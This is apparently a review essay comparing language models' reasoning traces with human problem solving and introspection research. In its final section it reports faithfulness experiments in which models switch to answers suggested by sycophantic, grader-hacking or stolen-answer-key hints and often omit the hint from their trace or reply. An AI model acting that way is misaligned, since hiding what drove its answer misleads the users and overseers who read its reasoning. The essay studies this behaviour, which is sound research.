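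These results don't show how closely the models resemble Schoenfeld's students, which would take a count of the same episodes in students' work on the same problems. A scheme made for people can also miss things that only models do. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), which applies a classification from education to models' traces, describes an earlier analysis that built its categories around DeepSeek-R1. In that analysis, R1 defines the problem, breaks it down, and then goes through repeated cycles of reconstruction before answering. Schoenfeld's list has no separate label for reworking the same solution several times. The finding that R1 defines the problem first also seems to conflict with the claim that models start solving too early, though the two analyses may classify a restated question differently.

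### Matching labels and matching processes

Every label in these studies is a judgment about wording. For example, the classifier for Schoenfeld's episodes takes only the current sentence and the one before it as input. It can identify a sentence that sounds like a check, but not whether the model would have changed its answer if the check had failed. A model could get these labels just by imitating the style of human text, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue.

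In an example from an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, a step labelled "verification" didn't correct a mistake. The example uses a classic puzzle about whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. One participant explained this in 166 tokens and never checked it aloud. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens. The trace included the false claim that the colours alternate along a diagonal, followed by "Wait, maybe there's another reason", which was labelled "verification". Later, the trace still described the black and white squares as balanced, although it correctly concluded that the dominoes couldn't cover the board.

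Li and colleagues place their representations and operations at Marr's algorithmic level, the level of the procedures a system actually uses, but the labels don't establish what those procedures are. Twelve elements, led by forward chaining, were significantly more common in the correct traces of both people and models. Li and colleagues say these shared elements could reflect what the problems demand of any reasoner. For example, any person or model writing out a correct solution to a story problem has to work forward from the numbers at some point, whatever process produced the solution.

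They propose testing this more directly by changing the result of one verification step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the pen problem, a researcher could replace "75 + 20 = 95, so that's right" with "75 + 20 = 85, so that's wrong". A model that relies on its checks should then go back to the subtraction, or at least notice that the new sum is false.

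## Effort and choices in models and people

Counting the tokens in a trace doesn't require the judgment that labelling it does. Psychologists have long used response times in a similar way. Logan, for example, timed people adding numbers to letters. Dawson also treats the relative difficulty of problems as one of the main kinds of evidence about algorithms. If a model writes more on the problems that take people longer, the same problems are at least demanding for both.

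### Tokens and seconds

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) compared the effort of reasoning models and people in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. An earlier version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

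Within one task, the measure is a correlation over all the problems:

r = correlation(log tokens, log response time)

The correlation is 1 if the two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 to 200 tokens counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000. To compare tasks, the researchers average the token counts and the times for each task and correlate the averages.

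Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within tasks and reached 0.97 across them. The second figure is more striking but probably less informative. It rests on seven points, with arithmetic at the low-effort end and ARC at the high-effort end for both people and models, and almost any sensible measure of effort would put those two in that order. A correlation of 0.57 within a task is harder to get, and it accounts for about a third of the variation in human times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

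Fedorenko pointed out that developers don't try to make models think like people, which makes the match more surprising. Her group's claim is only about how much work each problem takes, and they don't treat a model's reasoning trace as a record of its thinking. De Varda noted that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation doesn't happen in language.

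### Objections and replies

Three critical letters appeared in the same journal in 2026, and de Varda's group answered each of them.

Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism, and compared a bird with a car, presumably because both take longer on longer journeys although one has wings and the other an engine. In reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the match as a fact worth explaining, and placed it at the "rational" level, roughly Marr's computational level. In doing so, they conceded most of Dujmović's point. The result is still informative, because a model that wrote equally long traces for every problem would have failed the test.

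Yueqing Hu objected that a trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may help the model write what comes next without representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can track the effort of human thinking even if the trace is not faithful. This seems right, but it also means that a good correlation between length and effort is no evidence of faithfulness.

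Trace length may be unreliable too. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) call its correlation with problem complexity "brittle" in the subtitle of *Performative Thinking?*, which Hu and Wang cite in support of the scaffolding view. In the models trained on swapped maze traces, for example, trace length presumably has little to do with the maze the model is solving.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues argued that models may have learned how much to write for each type of problem, rather than adjusting their effort to each individual problem. They varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long reasoning traces for sums like 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with known sources of difficulty in arithmetic.

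Hu and Tianhong Wang then examined the same setting by running GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on the original tasks except ARC. The effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, traces were about the same length at high effort as at low effort. This weakens Vankov and colleagues' test, because the setting adds too few tokens to test whether extra tokens help.

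It also weakens Hu and Wang's main conclusion, that the match with human times doesn't depend on effort. The average correlation hardly changed between effort settings, but neither did trace length. They had said in advance that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change trace length. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well "effort matters" and "effort doesn't matter" predict the data, were between 0.41 and 0.43. A value of 0.42 means the data were about 2.4 times as likely if effort didn't matter. By the usual convention, moderate evidence requires a factor of at least three.

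Hu and Wang's comparisons within arithmetic are more useful. For example, 36 + 59 needs a carry and 36 + 53 doesn't, although the numbers are equally long. People were slower on sums with a carry when the problem was in digits (p = 0.007), but not reliably slower when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for sums with a carry in digits, at all three settings. A model that wrote a fixed amount for each type of problem wouldn't easily produce this difference. Hu and Wang count 47 of 48 such comparisons in the expected direction, but these are 16 comparisons, each run three times on nearly the same traces.

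A simpler explanation for the carry result is that writing out a carry takes extra words. A model that has learned to describe the school method, as Claude had, will write more when there is a carry, whatever the network computes internally.

### Prompt length and other tasks

A long question takes longer to read, and a model may restate more of it in its trace. Either effect could produce a correlation without any shared difficulty in the reasoning. Researchers can remove the part due to length with a partial correlation. If T is tokens, S is seconds and L is the length of the problem (all as logarithms), it is

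r(T, S | L) = [r(T, S) − r(T, L) × r(S, L)] / √{[1 − r(T, L)²] × [1 − r(S, L)²]}

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that problem length and human time correlated at 0.67, so it is important to control for length when comparing tokens with human time. For example, if tokens correlated with length at 0.60 and with human time at 0.40, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.67, or about zero, and the apparent match between tokens and human time would disappear.

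Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some facts. In one of Arthur's 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this task because the wording of a problem doesn't show how hard it is. The form of a syllogism partly shows its difficulty ("some A are not B" suggests a hard one), so a model could have learned which forms need a long trace.

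Even with length controlled, the traces of seven reasoning models still correlated with the times of 120 people, at between 0.23 and 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had the lowest correlation, 0.20, when asked to think step by step, but this wasn't reliably below DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that the correlation comes from the training of reasoning models.

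Arthur also reports that models and people make similar errors. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. With two options, 47.8% means people were split almost evenly, as they would be if they guessed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people and R1 find the same problems hard than that they choose the same wrong answers.

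Correlations can also depend heavily on what researchers average. In Davidson's *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. For individual decisions, the models' token counts and people's response times correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged across pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.93. Averaging removes noise, such as the delay when a participant looks away from the screen, but it also removes every difference between pairs with the same slurs. The high correlations therefore show that people and models agree on which kinds of pair are hard, but not whether they agree about a particular pair.

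The strength of this study is that Davidson set the difficulty in advance. The choice is easy if only one post contains a severe slur, but if both contain the same one, the reader has to weigh other things. People took about 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote 51 to 306% more. The posts were similar in length, and Davidson controlled for the number of input tokens where it varied. The task also had no correct answer, so the models can't simply have learned from rewards on it. Davidson acknowledges that they may still have learned to write at length about any close comparison.

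The match didn't extend to invented words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used data from Italian speakers who judged which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word. Either the word or the options were made up. The researchers computed eight correlations between token counts and human response times, covering two experiments, two prompts and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Only one correlation was statistically reliable (0.28, for o4-mini), and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The researchers controlled for how clearly the options differed, rather than for prompt length.

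However, each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation had to be about 0.28 to count as reliable. Several of the models in Arthur's study would have been near or below that threshold. The models also agreed with people's choices only slightly more often than chance, at best. They may not have been using the spelling cues that made some items easy for people, in which case there is no reason to expect their effort to match people's.

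### What happens after distillation

The result most directly relevant to fine-tuning comes from Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The first Chinese phrase refers to a man who tried to copy how people in Handan walked, failed, and forgot his own way of walking. Hu and colleagues asked whether something similar happens to a student model trained on a teacher's traces.

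They gave the six non-ARC tasks to DeepSeek-R1, to six models distilled from it (with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters), and to instruction-tuned versions of the models underlying those six. They also tested DeepSeek-V3.

| Models | Average accuracy | Mean correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 97.2% | 0.640 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.558 |
| Six distilled students | 90.0% | 0.341 |
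| Six instruction-tuned baselines | 85.7% | 0.534 |

The students were more accurate than the baselines, but their trace lengths matched human times much less well. They had learned the teacher's verbosity, with a similar overall spread of trace lengths, but not to write more on the problems that need more work. Problem by problem, the students' trace lengths correlated with R1's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the baselines, though the difference was not quite significant.

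Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation from 0.534 to 0.341 to a "Linear Inflation Law", but the law can't explain it. They found that a student's token count divided by its accuracy was about 2.44 times its baseline's, and concluded that students inflate their output by a fixed factor regardless of how complex the problem is. If a baseline writes 100 tokens on one problem and 400 on another, multiplying by 2.44 gives 244 and 976, and the second is still four times the first. On a logarithmic scale, every value rises by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. For the correlation to fall, the students must have lengthened some traces much more than others, in a way that had little to do with what people find hard.

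They also offer an explanation based on training, which is that supervised fine-tuning gives filler and crucial steps the same weight, whereas in reinforcement learning a long trace is reinforced because it led to a right answer. But GRPO with an outcome reward doesn't distinguish filler from crucial steps within an output either. The more important difference may be that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it can learn how much it needs to write.

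Hu and colleagues conclude that the human-like pattern emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation loses it. The claim about reinforcement learning is too strong, because DeepSeek-V3 and the baselines came fairly close to R1 without being reasoning models, and R1 itself went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues chose instruction-tuned baselines over raw ones, so the baselines may not be the exact models that DeepSeek started from. They also counted the whole response for the baselines but only the trace for the students.

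Noise may also explain part of the drop. Hu and colleagues took one output per problem, with the model always choosing its most probable token. Arthur found that this setting makes trace length a noisier measure, because models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. When he sampled many outputs at the recommended setting and averaged their lengths, GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.23 to 0.32, but DeepSeek-R1's barely changed. If the distilled students get stuck this way more often than their teacher, single outputs would make them look less human-like than they are.

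Even so, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34 while accuracy rose, which is a good reason to doubt that copying traces teaches a student to distribute its effort as people do. To find the cause, researchers could train the distilled students with reinforcement learning and see whether the correlation recovers. Hu and colleagues suggest using teacher traces as a starting point for such training, but they didn't test this.

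### Giving up and carrying on

The same problems can be hard for people and models, yet the two can respond differently to them. Someone stuck on a puzzle may give up after a minute, while a model may keep writing until it reaches a wrong answer. Both might still spend more time on hard problems on average, so the usual correlation between human and model effort would not show this difference.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data. On the ARC puzzles, model trace lengths and human times rose together, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models produced longer traces when they failed. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of 0.66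 on a logarithmic scale; e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52).

People failed in different ways. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter, so some stopped early and others worked hard and still failed. Human time on this task also includes filling in the grid, and adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the time difference between success and failure. The models' failed traces had more phrases like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length, so the models wrote as if they were in doubt but kept going.

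Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't. Comparing many attempts by one model would be a better test. The pattern was similar but weaker for intuitive reasoning. For relational reasoning, the pattern depended on how Wang fitted the data, and only five to eight errors per model provide little evidence.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, this difference is one of metacognitive control, which includes knowing when to quit. Rewarding correct answers does little to teach a model this, because a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens scores the same as one after 100 unless the developer adds a penalty for length.

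### One model for human and machine choices

Trace length is a single number that many different strategies could produce. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied choices instead. They designed a game that 46 people played 100 times each and language models played in text. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked at times, and then guesses which one is biased.

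Bayes' rule gives the right belief after every press. Each button starts at 25%. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is the biased one becomes

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.375

If it shows green, the probability falls to about 0.06. The best strategy is to keep pressing the available button most likely to be the biased one, then choose the most likely button at the end. This strategy wins 67.8% of games. People and the best models won about 61%.

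The game separates gathering evidence from using it, so Guiomar and colleagues could work out where each player lost. They calculated how often a perfect guesser would have won with the evidence that the player had gathered. Any shortfall of that rate from 67.8% is due to poor button presses, and the rest of the loss is due to a poor final guess. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort cut the loss from poor guesses by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. The effort setting can evidently matter a lot when a task is hard enough. Several models matched or beat people at using evidence, but every model was worse than people at gathering it.

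GPT-OSS-20B wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the rounds where it gathered evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final guess. Reasoning generally helped models least in the evidence-gathering rounds, which is another reason not to treat length as a measure of useful work.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted one mathematical model to the choices of both people and language models. It starts from the correct Bayesian beliefs and lets each player depart from them in a few ways, such as a habit of favouring certain buttons or a failure to take account of blocked ones. One parameter, β, describes memory. When β is positive, evidence from round u counts in round t with weight

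w = e^(−β(t − u))

With β = 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago has about 37% of its original weight. With β = 0, all evidence keeps its full weight, and with a negative β, the earliest evidence counts most. Two players who win equally often can have quite different settings, because one forgets evidence and the other doesn't use it when choosing.

Extended reasoning moved the language models' settings for accumulating evidence and turning beliefs into choices closer to the human ones. This is better evidence of similarity than equal scores would be because it also covers the players' errors, but Guiomar and colleagues acknowledge that it describes only behaviour.

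They therefore also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B and found activity that followed the round-by-round changes the fitted model predicted, which connects the description to something in the network. But any good player has to keep track of which button is most likely, so finding a running record of it in the network doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-20B keeps that record the way a person does.

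## How accurately people report their own reasoning

Researchers who compare a model's trace with what a person says, as Li and colleagues did with 1,346 think-aloud protocols, assume that people's words reflect their thinking reasonably well. Psychologists debated this assumption long before language models existed. Their experiments suggest that people are often wrong about what caused a choice but can report fairly well what they are thinking while they work.

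### Causes that people don't mention

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked people what had influenced their choices. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

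In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

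Those reasons could have been true. At a base rate of 10%, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it without the word pair. Even for the others, knowing the brand was part of the cause. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge this problem, and also that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

They argue that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. A stocking's knit seems a better reason for liking it than its place on a table. If so, an outsider who knows only the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected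 their ratings. Observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate (a correlation of 0.98), presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

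That is a good standard, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, and with five points a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The three low correlations therefore don't establish Nisbett and Wilson's claim that accuracy was "literally nil". The averages also don't show whether each person knew what had influenced her. Critics have objected to the original statistical tests, and a reanalysis found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

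### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when individual people give reasons that couldn't be right. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

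Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they reported in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. With unlimited time to choose and faces that looked quite different, they still noticed no more than 27% of switches as they happened.

When researchers switched the pictures participants had chosen, most participants explained the choice they hadn't made as readily as a real one. One participant who had picked a blonde woman said, "I chose her because she had dark hair." Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. Of the participants who noticed no switch, 84% thought they would notice if someone switched the pictures.

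*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents this method, called choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method clearly shows that people can sincerely explain a decision they never made, but it is less clear how often they do this in ordinary life. A participant holding the wrong photograph may accurately describe what she likes about it now but be mistaken about her earlier choice. Some explanations fitted only the original face, such as praising a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn, so people hadn't always lost their real reasons.

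### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The shopper defending a choice of stockings and the participant holding the wrong photograph were explaining choices they had already made, rather than thinking aloud as they chose. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that this difference matters greatly. In their account, people can report the information they are attending to, which they hold briefly in short-term memory. If a psychologist asks about something that never entered short-term memory, people have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

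Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report. The remarks in this table are invented for the pen problem.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Expected effect on the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words or numbers already in mind | "Ninety-five. Minus twenty. Seventy-five." | None |
| 2 | Puts an image or other nonverbal thought into words | "There's a pile of pens, and some are going." | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
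| 3 | Selects, explains or infers | "I added first because the sale came later." | May change its course |

Even a good report leaves things out. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might mention 315, the product of 7 and 45, because they have to hold it in memory. But an adult adding 3 and 4 just recalls 7 and has no steps to report. People also say less when a problem becomes very demanding, which may be when researchers most want to hear from them.

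The way a psychologist asks also affects how reliable the answer is. Someone who answers "yes" to "Did you use a subgoal?" could be guessing what the psychologist wants to hear. If they spontaneously say, "First I was trying to get the top row right," that is stronger evidence that they had that goal in mind.

Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon about a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Nisbett and Wilson note that some people had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and that all of them credited the useless hint. Ericsson and Simon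 point out that the only people who failed to mention the real hint were those who said the solution had come in a single step.

Both observations could be right. A hint that leads straight to an idea may leave people with nothing to remember about how they got it, and they may then explain it with whatever seems relevant.

Nisbett and Wilson also leave more room for think-aloud protocols than their conclusion suggests. They accept that people know what they are attending to and can report intermediate results, and they say their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people interrupted mid-process. But they don't count intermediate results as the process itself. Intermediate results were enough for Newell and Simon, who used them to test a theory of the process and didn't need the person to supply one. This seems the better position for research on problem solving, because a person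 who says "95" partway through a calculation has told us which sum they did first, even though they haven't explained how the brain adds.

### Whether speaking changes the thinking

A record of someone thinking aloud would be a poor guide to their silent thinking if talking changed how they solved problems. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell letter patterns apart and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the talkers took about 50% longer. Across 94 later comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants, thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (r = −0.03), although it tended to slow people down.

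Explaining their choices changes how well people perform. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, players move disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to give a reason for every practice move did much better on a harder version later. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons silently benefited as much as those who gave them aloud, so the benefit evidently came from finding reasons rather than from speaking.

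Thinking aloud can also affect some people or tasks even if its average effect is near zero. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns. Other studies, mostly on recognizing faces and solving puzzles that depend on a sudden insight, have found that it can hinder people. Researchers comparing models with people should therefore also have some people solve the same problems silently, and compare at least their accuracy with that of people who think aloud.

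### Reasons as arguments

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber offer an explanation of why people so easily give reasons that may not have influenced them. According to their argumentative theory (*Why Do Humans Reason?*, 2011), the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments. Someone trying to persuade has little use for the case against their own view, so the theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons that support their side. It also predicts that they will be more critical of other people's arguments than of their own.

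In 2016, Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall tested the second prediction using a version of choice blindness. Participants solved logic problems and gave their reasons, and later saw one of their own arguments presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer, so they were judging it partly on its merits.

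The main objection to Mercier and Sperber's theory is that people also reason alone, and often do it well. The person who spent twenty minutes on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT needed to find the right digits and had no opponent to persuade. Mercier and Sperber can fairly reply that reasoning may have uses other than the one it evolved for, but then we can't use the theory to determine whether a particular report is a record of problem solving or a justification. The theory is most useful as a warning about explanations that people write for readers, such as those in some supervised fine-tuning datasets.

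### Reasoning without language

Even an honest verbal report might translate thinking that didn't happen in words. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that much reasoning doesn't depend on language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little during arithmetic or logic.

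Language may still help people who have it to reason, even if reasoning is possible without it. People with aphasia usually learned arithmetic with the help of words, before their injury. Ericsson and Simon describe recordings of electrical activity in the speech muscles of people silently solving Raven's Matrices. The activity increased as the items got harder, and people seemed to use words to pick out features they might otherwise have missed.

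In another study they describe, teenagers who sang "la, la" during a figure-reasoning test did as well as those who described the figures silently to themselves, which suggests that the task was mainly nonverbal. But those who had to say aloud how the figures were alike or different did better than both groups, though more slowly. Language can evidently improve reasoning that doesn't require it, so we shouldn't assume that the words in a protocol are the form in which the person was thinking.

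### How far the analogy with traces goes

A reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud protocol in its timing, since the model writes it before the answer. This similarity does not show that traces are reliable under Ericsson and Simon's conditions, because those conditions rest on a theory of human memory in which people report the same information they are using. Nobody has established an equivalent for language models. A network's internal states can carry information that never appears in the text, and instructing the model to "say what you are thinking" does not guarantee that it will write that information down.

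In the ideal think-aloud study, the person would have solved the problem the same way without speaking. A model, however, can build on what it has written, so its trace is more like working on paper, or giving a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi. A trace can also be useful without being a report of anything, as the swapped maze traces were.

Training also differs between people and models. People learn at school to show their working, but a participant in a think-aloud study isn't rewarded for remarks that lead to correct answers. Fine-tuning directly shapes what a model writes, without checking whether the text matches the model's internal computation.

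The human experiments on later explanations are comparable to a different kind of model output, the account a model gives after it has answered. When Claude said it had carried the 1, it gave the explanation that any observer familiar with school arithmetic would have guessed. Researchers could apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard by giving a second model only the question and answer and asking it to guess how the first model reached that answer. If the first model's account is no more accurate than the guess, it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

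Unfaithful traces can mislead the people who rely on them. Developers sometimes excuse these traces because people also rationalize, but that doesn't help the reader. If a model copies 75 from an answer key and writes sums to justify it, as many pupils might, a teacher reading the trace will wrongly conclude that the model can do the sums.

People and models can misreport their reasoning for different reasons, so human rationalizing doesn't explain the model's behaviour. A person may misreport a cause because it never entered short-term memory or because they have forgotten it. A model may write a misleading trace because it learned from justifications of known answers or because its reward depended only on the answer. Models may also pick up habits of rationalization from human text, but showing this would take experiments on their training. Psychologists can often get a better report by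 asking people sooner, but that is not an obvious remedy for models, because their trace already comes before the answer.

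## Tests of whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer

Researchers can run a language model twice from the same starting point and change one thing between runs, which psychologists can't do with a person. They can add something to the question, edit the trace, or alter the network's internal states, and see whether the answer changes. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

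### Adding a hint to the question

The hint test has much the same design as Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with word pairs. Suppose the pen problem is multiple choice, with the options 65, 75, 85 and 95. A researcher asks the plain question, and the model picks 75. The researcher then asks again with an extra sentence, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is 65." If the model switches to 65, the sentence presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges it. The score is

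faithfulness rate = (switches that the trace attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased prompts by crediting an answer to an authority, or by giving worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their traces didn't mention it.

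In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

Young then gave similar hints to 12 open models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer 10,276 times. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace treated the answer as depending on the hint. As a second measure, a program accepted any trace that contained a phrase referring to the hint, such as "the professor said", and three other models voted on the rest.

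| Hint | What it would add to the pen problem | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose 65 in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it's 65 | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give 65 as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
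| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects 65 | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got 65 from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The table omits the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, because it added no words that a trace could mention.

Sycophancy has the second-lowest rate by one measure and the highest by the other, probably because a trace can mention a hint without attributing the answer to it. A model might write "The professor says 65, but I'll work it out myself" and then make a mistake that leads to 65. A phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

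DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints with Sonnet as the judge, almost double its score in Anthropic's study. Young gives three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and updates to the model. The finding that R1 hides its hints 61% of the time therefore depends as much on the particular hints and judge used as on R1 itself.

Young suggests that models find it harder to acknowledge social pressure than rule-breaking, because consistency and sycophancy have the lowest rates. This may be true, but chance could explain part of the consistency result, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. The 12 models received each kind of hint 5,976 times in total. If chance alone moved 3% of the answers to the hinted option, it would produce 179 switches, more than a quarter of the switches for consistency but only about 6% of those for unethical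 information. The test would count those traces as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no influence. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence to the question instead of the hint and counting how many answers move to the same option.

How often a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

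### Hints in the trace and in the visible answer

Reasoning models write a separate reply after the trace, and many users read only the reply. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the reply in 0.5%.

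This table combines the two papers for seven of the models.

| Model | Trace acknowledges the hint, according to Sonnet | Same, according to the second measure | Hint words in the trace but not the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
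| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

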